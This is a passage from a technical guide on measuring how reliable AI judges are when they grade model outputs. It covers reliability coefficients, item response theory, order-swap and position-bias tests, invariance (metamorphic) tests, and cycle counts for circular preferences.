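The middling omega values are hard to interpret. The paper's formula for omega describes all 100 runs pooled together. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a pooled reliability of 0.70 would imply about 0.02 for a single run, which would make one verdict almost random. More likely, the values are middling because omega assumes scores ordered from low to high, whereas these verdicts were letters assigned to the answers in random order.

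Very high values are easier to misuse. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used an AI judge to rate how far AI sellers coordinated with each other. Over repeated runs, Cronbach's alpha was 0.995 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.948. The paper concludes that "meaningful judgment reliability can be achieved without human raters". That is fair as a claim about stability, but the paper also treats the figures as support for using the judge to measure coordination, and they cannot show that its ratings measure coordination.

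### An item response model of the judge

Exam statisticians often use item response theory, which predicts whether a student will get a question right from the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, adapted it to judges. The quality of an answer replaces the student's ability, and versions of the judge's prompt replace the questions. There are four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The probability that an answer of quality q gets a score of at least k under version p is

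P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (q − b)))

where b is the quality at which this version has an even chance of giving k or more, and a is how sharply the version separates good answers from bad. Each version has its own a and its own set of b values, but all four share the same q for each answer. "Quality" here means whatever the four versions have in common, so it includes any bias that they share.

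The method has two phases. Phase 1 uses no human ratings and computes two measures:

- Prompt consistency starts from answers that received the same score under one version, and takes the variance of their estimated quality, averaged over the scores. The measure is the standard deviation of this average across the four versions, divided by its mean. Choi and colleagues accept values below 0.1.
- Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities, divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. They accept values above 0.7.

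Judges that pass go on to phase 2, which compares their estimated qualities with estimates fitted to human ratings.

Choi and colleagues tested seven models, and none passed phase 1 on every criterion. The two measures detect different problems. When the models judged images, marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but prompt consistency ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, well outside the limit.

Choi and colleagues take low marginal reliability to mean that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that marginal reliability depends partly on how much the answers vary in quality, so a good judge can fall below 0.7 on a batch of similar answers. Choi and colleagues do put quality on a standard scale, with an expected variance of 1, but this doesn't solve the problem because rescaling a narrow batch also increases the judge's noise in proportion.

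Their own results support Zhu. All seven models scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when they judged, yes or no, whether replies in a dialogue were understandable. Because all seven scored low on the same criterion, the cause is more likely to be the material or the scale than the models. When GPT-4o judged how natural the replies sounded, it scored 0.57 with a three-point scale and 0.95 with a five-point scale. Two extra points on a scale are unlikely to give a model a fundamental capability it lacked. A score below the 0.7 cut-off is therefore better read as a sign that this judge, scale and batch do not work well together.

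### Choosing a coefficient

A reliability study should therefore start with a stated question and vary what that question is about. For example, repeated runs of the same instruction can't show whether its wording affects the scores. Zhu simulated a judge that always gave the same score under a given wording but changed its scores between wordings. This judge's test-retest reliability would be 1. Across studies with three wordings, its reliability averaged 0.87 but mostly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, so three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. Kishore suggests six to ten.

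| Question | What to vary | What to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Will the judge repeat its verdict? | Runs | Variance between runs |
| Does the wording of the instruction matter? | Wordings, with repeated runs | Variance from wordings and from answers × wordings |
| Would another model rank the answers the same way? | Judge models, with repeated runs | Variance from answers × models |
| Do the checklist lines rank the answers consistently? | Nothing: one run is enough | KR-20 or Cronbach's alpha |
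| Would a pass survive a different sample of checklist lines? | Nothing: one run is enough | Livingston-Lewis accuracy |
| How often is the judge right? | Nothing: this needs gold labels | Accuracy against the gold labels |

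## Swapping the answers: order effects

A pairwise judge reads one answer before the other, and the order often affects which one it prefers, though it should not. Repeating the request in the same order cannot reveal this effect, so the tester has to run the judge on each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

### Running the swap

The judge replies with a position, which the tester has to translate back into an answer. If answer X comes first and answer Y second, a verdict of A means X, but after the swap it means Y. A judge that returns A both times has therefore chosen X once and Y once.

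The tester should decide how to count ties before the run, because published studies differ. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any change as an error, including a move from a tie to a preference. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) drops every pair with a tie and counts only reversals. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) calls a pair order-sensitive if one or both orders produce a tie. A pair with two ties is therefore consistent under the first rule, excluded under the second and order-sensitive under the third. The first rule also lets a judge look consistent by always calling ties. The safest approach is to report reversals separately from moves to or from a tie.

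Order-swap tests also need a rule for handling malformed replies. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), combining one model's verdicts from both orders seemed to make it less accurate, because it had judged 67 pairs correctly in the first order but gave no valid reply for them in the second.

### Flip rate and position bias

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers in both orders and never calls a tie. On 700 pairs it prefers the same answer both times. On 250 it picks whichever answer comes first, and on 50 whichever comes second. Its preferred answer changes on those 300 pairs, so the flip rate is 30%.

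Position bias concerns the 2,000 presentations. Each of the 700 stable pairs gives the first position one win and one loss. The 250 pairs add 500 wins and the 50 pairs add none, so the first position wins 1,200 times out of 2,000, or 60%, and the position bias is 0.10. Had the 300 flips split evenly, 150 each way, the flip rate would still be 30% but the first position would win exactly half the time, and the bias would be zero. In general, without ties,

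position bias = |flips towards first − flips towards second| / (2 × number of pairs)

so the bias can never exceed half the flip rate. A bias of zero does not show that order is harmless, because the judge may favour the first position on some questions and the second on others. Some papers report the same two properties as "position consistency" and "preference fairness", as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains.

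A modest bias can change a conclusion. Suppose the pairs compare a new system with an old one, and the new system wins 420 of the 700 stable pairs. If the tester had always put the new system first, the new system would have won 420 + 250 comparisons, or 67%. If the tester had always put it second, it would have won 420 + 50, or 47%, and looked like the worse system. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own main comparisons, which always put the reference answer first.

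The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found that most judges favoured the first position, but JEV, the automated judge in *JEV versus LLMs*, leans towards the second. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the first answer won the majority of Yagubyan's trials on 17 of 29 questions, which is too small a sample to distinguish no bias from a large one. For the judge in the example, the 95% margin of error on the bias would be about ±0.05 with 100 pairs and ±0.016 with 1,000.

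### Separating order from noise

Some flips are random error. A judge that picks X on 80% of runs, whatever the order, will pick a different answer after 32% of swaps. To separate random error from order effects, the tester needs at least two runs in each order, or four calls per pair.

Let p be the probability that the judge prefers X when X comes first, and q the probability when X comes second. Two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the order. Subtracting the average of those two gives

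flip rate − same-order disagreement = (p − q)²

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, the flip rate is 34%, but 30 points of that is noise. The first position wins 60% of the time, as in the example above, but here most of the flips would have happened without a swap. Averaged over many pairs, the flip rate minus the noise also detects order effects that favor the first position in some pairs and the second in others, and so cancel out in the position bias.

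Order often affects real judges' verdicts far more than noise does. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran four small open models with random sampling off. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the model. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested judges of edited images. Repeating an identical request reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of verdicts, and swapping the order reversed up to 60.9%. Both maximums came from Qwen3.5, so even the judge with the most noise was affected much more by order.

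A very high flip rate can be enough to show that a judge favors a position rather than choosing at random. A judge that picked at random among A, B and a tie, with no preference for a position, would change its verdict on at most two thirds of swaps. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a flip rate of 76.2% for Llama 3 8B over 1,120 pairs, so the model was often choosing answers by their position.

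### Stable judges that depend on order

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of the two kinds of consistency. It collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges at temperature 0, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or minimized. On MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Models from one family could differ widely, as Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125.

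Those two biased judges were also the most stable. Over repeated runs on MT-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.992 for Qwen and 0.988 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the highest of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for stability. A team that had only repeated its requests would have picked one of them. (Their validation checklist accordingly asks for both measurements.)

Without ties, a judge's bias could be at most half its flip rate, but nine of the 17 judges exceed that limit. Qwen's bias of 0.192 is larger than even its full flip rate on MT-Bench, 0.189. Ties, which MT-Bench allows, may explain this. If a tie counts as a failure to win, a judge that often calls ties gets a high bias figure without favouring either position, and one that called every pair a tie would score 0.5. The paper's definitions don't make clear whether ties were counted this way.

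The flip rates support the finding about stability regardless of the answer. Qwen almost always repeated its verdict when the order stayed the same, but after a swap it changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs, which have an objectively correct answer in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

JudgeBench is the harder test, and 13 of the 17 judges flipped more often on it. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 12.7% to 38.0%. But Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 3.5% to 2.0%, probably because these two could usually work out the correct answer. Excluding ties, they matched the JudgeBench labels about 96% of the time, compared with 66% for Llama. If a judge can solve a difficult question that has a clear answer, comparing the two responses is easy, but two decent chatbot replies may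 be nearly tied for any judge.

These results came from judges with reasoning switched off, so they may not fully apply to judges that think before answering. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that Qwen 3 4B was less affected by position bias in its thinking mode, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cases of extreme position bias when the prompt did not ask for written reasoning. The two papers used different models and methods, so a team should run the swap with the reasoning setting it will use.

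### Close comparisons flip most

JEV gives a probability for its chosen option, so flips can be broken down by confidence. Of the pairs where that probability was below 0.50, 36.6% flipped, while none of the 12,103 pairs above 0.95 did. The pairs below 0.50 were a fifth of the total but accounted for about 84% of the flips.

LLMAdBench consists almost entirely of close comparisons. Ai and colleagues took 258 conversations and inserted an advertisement at four places in the chatbot's answer. The judge compares two of the resulting versions, which have the same answer and advertisement apart from some local wording, and chooses between them on criteria such as naturalness or overall preference. Eight frontier models judged every pair in both orders. Their mean swap error was 31.40%, and the lowest was 24.36%. Labelling the advertisement as sponsored reduced the mean from 33.87% to 28.93%.

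Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the eight, flipped on under 4% of MT-Bench pairs but changed at least 24% of their verdicts here. Part of the gap comes from the counting rule. The prompt told judges to call a tie when unsure, and any move to or from a tie counts as an error, so the paper overstates the result when it says the steadiest models "reverse" a quarter of their decisions. The reliability checks also didn't include repeat runs in the same order, so some of the 31% may be noise. Even so, a low flip rate on a standard benchmark clearly doesn't guarantee a low rate on a task with finer distinctions.

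The check is still necessary with newer models. In two experiments on AI agents, *mimeo* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict about quality after the swap on 54% and 75% of pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 32% and 35%.

### What to do with the pairs that flip

There are four common treatments, and they give different results for the new system in the example:

| Treatment | Result for the new system | What it can hide |
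|---|---|---|
| Average the two orders | Wins 57%, counting each flip as half a win | How much of the result rests on order |
| Call each flip a tie | 42% wins, 28% losses, 30% ties | Which ties are answers of equal quality |
| Discard the flips | Wins 60% of the remaining 700 | The closest comparisons |
| Escalate to a person or another judge | Depends on the new verdicts | Errors among the pairs that did not flip |

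Averaging the verdicts from both orders is a sensible default for comparing systems, since each system benefits equally from the favoured position. It mainly protects against an unfair order, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* concludes that it does not improve accuracy. Both verdicts also concern the same pair, so a team that counts them as independent observations will overstate its sample size.

Averaging also leaves a less obvious distortion, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out. Suppose a judge prefers X 98% of the time when X comes first and 20% when it comes second. The average is 59%, which looks like a weak preference. If the position instead adds a constant amount to the log-odds, the usual assumption in statistical models of paired comparisons, then removing that amount gives 78%. The pull of the position leaves little room for quality to affect the verdict. For answers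 of nearly equal quality, averaging shrinks the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by a factor of about

1 − D²

where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good answers than the second. If it picks the first 90% of the time, D is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and the apparent sensitivity falls to 36% of its real value. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the position effect explicitly. On MT-Bench this moved GPT-4 ahead of an early Claude model into first place, in line with human votes. There are limits to what such a correction can rescue. One judge in their data picked the first answer in over 99% of swapped presentations, which leaves almost nothing to estimate quality from.

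Fitting such a model requires judgments with the answers in both orders. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a single order, a real preference for X is mathematically indistinguishable from a pull towards X's position.

Calling flips ties gives the same 57% if each tie later counts as half a win. This is more cautious when someone needs a verdict on each pair, but it mixes answers that the judge finds equal with answers that it cannot compare consistently. Discarding the flips raises the new system's win rate from 57% to 60% only because it removes pairs on which the judge had no stable preference. It can also remove a large share of the data, and Qwen3.5 would lose most of its image comparisons. *What Proves You Wrong* handles this well by building its ranking from the stable pairs and publishing the order-sensitive ones alongside as unresolved by the judge.

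Escalation sends the flipped pairs to a new judge, so the extra effort goes to cases where the first judge's verdict changed with the order. The new judge needs its own swap test, and the pairs that didn't flip still need some scrutiny. In the study by Shaik and colleagues, the verdict from the first ordering matched the JudgeBench reference on 47–51% of the pairs that flipped, about what guessing would achieve. It matched on 60–69% of the pairs that didn't flip, so roughly a third of the stable verdicts were wrong.

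None of these treatments corrects a bias toward a property of the answer itself, such as its length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for long answers in cheap models, though not in frontier ones. A judge that always picks the longer answer picks it in both orders, so its flip rate and position bias are both zero.

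## Rewording and reformatting: invariance tests

To detect a preference for long answers, a tester has to change an answer's length without making the answer better or worse, then see whether the judge's verdict changes. This is an invariance test, and it also works for wording, layout or any other feature that shouldn't matter. The tester doesn't need to know the correct verdict, only that the edit doesn't change it.

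### Testing without a right answer

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. They normally test a program by comparing its output with a known right answer, but for many programs nobody has one. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, gave the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is hard to confirm that a reported route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can run the program again with the start and destination swapped. If the two distances differ, at least one is wrong, though both may be wrong even if they match. The rule may not hold in a network with one-way links, so the tester needs to understand the problem well enough to know where it applies.

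A metamorphic relation is a rule that specifies how a program's outputs must relate when its inputs are related in a certain way. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this idea to language software with a method called CheckList. It includes invariance tests and directional tests, where an edit should move the output in a known way. In one invariance test, they replaced place names in tweets about airlines, a change that should not affect whether a tweet sounds positive or negative. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of these tests, and they did not need labels for the tweets to measure this.

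### Which edits preserve the correct verdict

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the construct. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that formatting can be irrelevant to faithfulness (whether a summary sticks to its source) but directly relevant to professionalism. Similarly, extra detail should lower a score for concision, but may raise one for coverage. No fixed list of edits is therefore safe for every judge. These are the usual candidates:

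| Edit | Correct verdict stays the same if | It may change if |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | The construct concerns content, and every claim and qualification survives | The construct includes style or clarity |
| Paraphrase the instruction | The criterion, threshold and labels keep their meaning | "Must not" becomes "should avoid" |
| Relabel the options | The tester keeps their order and translates the labels back | The new labels suggest a ranking, as "1" and "2" might |
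| Change the layout | The construct concerns content | The construct includes readability or professionalism, or spacing carries meaning, as in some code |
| Add irrelevant padding | The padding makes no new claims and length doesn't matter | The construct includes concision or relevance |
| Translate the answer | The construct concerns facts and the translation is accurate | The construct includes fluency, or the user asked for a particular language |
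| Change the rating scale | The tester compares rankings instead of raw scores | The new scale has too few levels to separate the answers |

Translating an answer into French and back to English tests whether paraphrasing changes the judge's verdict, because the judge still reads English. To test whether the language itself affects the verdict, the judge has to read the French version.

### Running the test

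Suppose a judge scores news summaries from 1 to 10 for faithfulness, and its users suspect that it favours bullet points.

1. **Choose the relation.** Here it is that turning paragraphs into bullet points leaves the faithfulness score unchanged. The tester should write this down before seeing any scores.
2. **Generate the edits.** A script can change the layout or relabel options, while paraphrasing usually takes a language model. Everything else in the request stays the same.
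3. **Verify the edits.** Someone compares each edited summary with the original, without seeing the judge's scores, and rejects any whose meaning has changed.
4. **Set a noise tolerance.** The judge scores the unedited summaries twice. If 95% of the repeat scores fall within one point of the first, a change of more than one point is a reasonable definition of a violation.
5. **Count the violations.** About 5% of summaries would cross that threshold without any edit, so only violations beyond that rate are evidence that layout matters.

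When the verdict is pass or fail, every change counts, so the tester doesn't need to set a tolerance. The tester measures how often verdicts change after rewording or reformatting, then subtracts how often they change on identical requests.

Checking that a rewording preserves the meaning takes the most work. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether it complied with a written safety policy. The researchers reworded the policy and kept the record the same. Three annotators then compared 500 pairs of policies on six points, including the exceptions, the burden of proof and the threshold for a violation. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed on the first attempt.

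The other steps take little effort to repeat. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) notes that once a relation is defined, it can be applied to any number of inputs. He suggests starting with five to ten relations and rerunning the tests whenever the model or prompt changes.

### Subtracting the judge's own disagreement

Weng and colleagues also sent each original request three times at temperature 0 to measure how often the verdict changed without any rewording. The rates below combine three kinds of equivalent rewrite: new sentence structure, new vocabulary, and exceptions moved to a separate section at the front.

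| Judge | Verdicts changed on a repeat | Verdicts changed after a rewrite | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 7.9% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 8.7% | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 5.5% | −0.8 |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes also happen when the wording stays the same, and its excess is too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely changes its judgment on a repeat, so nearly all its changes come from the rewrite. Without the repeats, GPT-5.4-mini would look almost twice as sensitive to wording as Haiku. The figures for Gemini leave out malformed replies, and counting those as changes would raise its excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

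Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek and Haiku, with excesses of 9.1 and 6.4 points, respectively. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a new position may make a different obligation more prominent, so even a certified edit may not be perfectly neutral.

They also rate GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier model in the study, as "Fragile", although rewriting caused it no extra changes. The rating comes from a separate measure, the share of changes that occurred on clear-cut cases after an equivalent rewrite. This share was 31%, but the measure doesn't subtract noise. Changes scattered at random would give about 30%, because about half the cases were clear-cut and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent. The result is therefore weak evidence that wording affects this judge.

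In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) applied the same correction to 25 judges and 880 items. They gave each judge two versions of an instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and sent each version twice. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. It lowered agreement by 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

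The rating scale explains much of this difference. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sorted the same coherence ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most of the disagreements were only one point apart, and a judge with five options has more neighbouring scores it could give instead. Violation rates are therefore hard to compare between scales with different numbers of options.

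Subtracting noise can also make an unstable judge look robust. Let p be the probability that a judge answers yes under one wording and q the probability under another. As with order swaps, the excess disagreement is (p − q)². If the judge always answers yes under the first wording and always answers no under the second, the excess is 1. If noise reverses 20% of its verdicts under each wording, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so the excess falls to 0.36, although the underlying effect of the wording has not changed.

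Bellibatlu and colleagues found a case of this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the coherence ratings. When they called the model directly, its ratings agreed on 99.8% of repeats and 79.2% of rewordings, a gap of 20.6 points. When they ran it through agent software that sent items in batches of fifty, agreement fell to 68.4% on repeats and 56.0% on rewordings, a gap of only 12.4 points. The judge was less stable on both measures but appeared less sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret an excess when agreement on repeats is below 90%. This rule is sensible, though they chose the cutoff after a pilot.

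### The Judge Reliability Harness

Generating and checking edits by hand is slow, and two recent tools automate much of it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from the RAND Corporation. A language model makes a fixed set of edits to existing answers. It changes the layout in three ways (blank lines, extra spaces and indentation), paraphrases the answer, and writes a longer and a shorter version. The test set also includes identical copies, which serve as a retest, and rewrites that should reverse the verdict. A second model checks the edits, and a person can accept, correct or reject them before they go to the judge.

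Human review mattered much more for transcripts of AI agents than for single answers. The reviewers corrected none of the single answers, but they had to change 14 of the 16 transcripts that had been edited to break the rules.

Dev and colleagues tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and concluded that formatting disrupts judges more than paraphrasing does, but their results on student essays don't support this. On these essays, scored from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected score to 60% of the paraphrased versions but to only 35%, 52.5% and 40% of the versions with the three layout changes. The rate for identical copies was similarly low, at 37.5%, so the low rates can't be attributed to formatting.

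The harness compares each verdict with an expected label, so a judge that disagreed with the label from the start fails the test even if the edit doesn't change its verdict. To measure invariance, the tester should compare the judge's verdicts on the original and edited answers. Each layout test also used only ten essays, so one essay changes a judge's result by ten percentage points. On FORTRESS, a set of questions about misuse, the pattern was the reverse, with 57.5% for paraphrases and at least 72.5% for every layout change.

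### SANE

Another problem with a fixed menu is that no edit suits every construct. Ludwick and Hsiao's system, SANE, instead writes new tests for each judge. An AI agent reads the judge's criterion, its code and some sample inputs. Working from general requirements such as robustness, it lists the abilities the judge needs. It then writes recipes, each with an edit and the expected effect on the score, and applies them to real texts. For a toxicity judge, one recipe adds a belittling remark without any swear words, after which the score should not fall by more than a noise tolerance.

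Generated tests can be wrong, so SANE asks three questions about their validity:

- Does the recipe fit the criterion? A test that forbids a professionalism judge to react to sloppy formatting would not.
- Does the edited text realise the recipe? A "paraphrase" that drops a claim would not.
- Does the expected relation apply to this particular text? A recipe may be sound in general and still have exceptions.

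Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness on five criteria. They used Claude Opus 5 to generate both sets of tests and switched off human review. For each recipe that fitted its criterion, they checked ten texts. If at least six of the ten passed the other two questions, the recipe and its valid texts became a validated test family.

| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
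|---|---|---|
| Candidate recipes | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes that fit the criterion | 108 | 25 |
| Texts that realise a fitting recipe | 71% | 86% |
| Of those, texts to which the relation applies | 99% | 99% |
| Validated test families | 77 | 21 |

The success rates are almost the same, 58% for SANE and 60% for the harness. SANE has more validated families because it proposes more recipes, whereas the harness's 35 candidates are seven recipes applied to five criteria. SANE's recipes were more likely to fit the criterion, but its texts were less likely to follow them, probably because its edits are more specific. SANE's lead also shrinks if all ten texts have to be valid, with 22 of its families remaining against 14 for the harness.

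These yields depend on another AI judge, since panels of three GPT-5.2 verdicts answered all the validity questions and no person checked them. The fault counts are even less certain. Ludwick and Hsiao report that 31 of SANE's families exposed a fault, compared with 10 for the harness, but they counted a family after a single violation and scored each text only once, so some of those faults may be noise that exceeded the tolerance.

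### False alarms from edits that change the meaning

If a paraphrase turns "the drug may help" into "the drug helps", a judge of factual accuracy is right to change its verdict, but an invariance test would still record a violation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how common such false alarms are. They studied ordinary language tasks, such as answering questions and detecting sentiment, but many of their edits are also used to test judges. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 in about 561,000 tests. The models violated the relation in 18% of the tests.

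The researchers then read more than 900 of the violations and judged 62% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a paper about the software behind the study, describes a real fault in which extra spaces in a question about glaciers changed GPT-4o's answer from "unknown" to "cirque". The false alarm rate varied from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, so a single average is a poor guide to any particular test.

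Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. One simulated typo turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, making the question hard to understand. Other edits were safe for one task but not for another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" is harmless in a question about buildings, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may make the review more positive.

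Some false alarms occurred because the software compared free-text answers using a similarity score, which sometimes failed to match two different ways of saying that the answer was unknown. Judges mostly avoid this problem because their verdicts are scores or fixed labels.

Repeating the test doesn't expose a faulty edit. Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests ten times in all. Of the false alarms due to faulty edits, 46% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. A faulty edit changes the meaning of the input in every run, so the difference in the model's answers can persist. Subtracting the judge's retest disagreement removes noise but leaves these false alarms in the count.

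The tester should verify edits before seeing the verdicts. A tester who checks only the edits that changed a verdict and discards the faulty ones will underestimate the violation rate, because faulty edits that didn't change a verdict still count as passes.

A faulty instruction can affect every item and every judge. An earlier version of JudgeSense had an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answer labels, which inflated disagreement for every judge. When many judges fail on the same edit, it makes sense to check the edit first. Real sensitivity to wording seems to vary more from judge to judge. In the safety study, any two judges shared less than a fifth of their changed cases.

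### What a pass shows

Passing an invariance test shows that the judge ignored a particular surface feature, within the range of edits tried. It provides no evidence about other features. For example, a judge whose scores stay the same across new layouts and paraphrases may still reward a confident tone.

A pass also requires enough data to detect a failure. In JudgeSense, most tasks had 250 items per judge, but 36 of the 87 interpretable results were smaller than the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. A sample of that size can show no clear excess even if wording has an effect of several points.

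Passing an invariance test also doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings gets a perfect score in JudgeSense. Similarly, a judge that called every agent safe without reading the policy would pass any test that reworded the policy. In the large study of language tasks, the relation held in about 80% of the tests, but the model's original answer was wrong in roughly a third of those.

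Results may not carry over to another prompt either. When Weng and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from having the smallest excess of the four smaller judges to having the largest.

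## Checking for circular preferences: transitivity

Repeating, swapping and rewording all test one comparison at a time. A judge can pass all of these tests and still have circular preferences, such as preferring answer X to answer Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No ranking of the three answers matches all three verdicts, so if the correct verdicts form a ranking, at least one of the judge's verdicts must be wrong.

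A judge's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. To look for cycles, a tester takes three or more answers to the same question and has the judge compare every pair.

### Counting cycles

Eight answers make 28 pairs and 56 triples. If a judge tosses a coin for each pair, each triple has eight equally likely results, two of which are cycles (one in each direction). About a quarter of this judge's triples, or 14 of the 56, will therefore be cyclic, which is the baseline for interpreting any cycle count.

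The tester doesn't have to inspect the triples one by one. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats both of the others. An answer with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so

cycles = number of triples − sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all answers

Take four answers, which make six pairs and four triples:

| Pair | W–X | W–Y | W–Z | X–Y | X–Z | Y–Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | W | W | Z | X | X | Y |

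W and X have two wins each, and Y and Z have one each. The sum is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so there are 4 − 2 = 2 cycles. In one, W beats X, X beats Z, and Z beats W. In the other, W beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats W. Both come from the single verdict that puts Z above W.

If the judge had put W above Z but Y above X, the wins would be 3, 2, 1 and 0, and there would be no cycles, because swapping two neighbours just produces a different ranking. With eight answers, reversing the preference between the top and bottom answers creates six cycles. A cycle count is therefore most sensitive to inconsistencies between answers that are far apart in the judge's ranking.

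*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends a coefficient that the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940. It is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the maximum possible number. For eight answers, the maximum is 20 and a random judge averages 14, which gives a coefficient of about 0.30. For four answers, the maximum is 2 and a random judge averages 1, which gives about 0.50. Coefficients are therefore hard to compare between sets of different sizes.

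The absence of cycles in a small set of answers is also weak evidence of consistency, because a judge choosing at random has a 38% chance of judging four answers without a cycle. With eight answers, the chance falls to about one in 6,700. If comparing every pair is impractical, the tester can compare a random sample of pairs and count cycles among the triples in which all three pairs were compared. Pokharel and colleagues show that this gives an unbiased estimate, but sampling half the pairs leaves only about an eighth of the triples complete.

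### Repeated runs and ties

Suppose a judge's verdicts follow a fixed ranking, except that noise reverses each one with probability 0.2. A triple is then cyclic with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. A majority vote over three runs cuts the reversals to 10.4% and the cycles to 9.3%. But some judges may have circular preferences, choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X on 80% of runs each. A single run then produces that cycle or its reverse 52% of the time, and a majority vote over three runs does so 72% of the time. Voting makes cycles caused by noise less common and cycles caused by circular preferences more common, so it helps to report the count both with and without voting.

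Ties change the count much more. With three possible verdicts per pair, a triple has 27 possible results. Of these, 13 fit a ranking that allows ties and 14 violate transitivity, but only two of the 14 are cycles. The other 12 include cases such as X tied with Y, Y tied with Z, and X preferred to Z. A judge that picks at random among a win, a loss and a tie produces cycles in 7% of triples but violations in 52%. Readers therefore need to know whether a "non-transitivity rate" includes ties to interpret it. Recording every order flip as a tie also turns order effects into transitivity violations.

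### More violations when the models are close

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studies AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline model. This works well only if the judge's preferences are transitive, since otherwise a different baseline could produce a different ranking.

Their judges returned a probability that one answer is better than the other, which the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. They calculated two measures for each set of three chatbots. One is the violation rate, the percentage of prompts on which the three verdicts fit no ranking. Any probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie.

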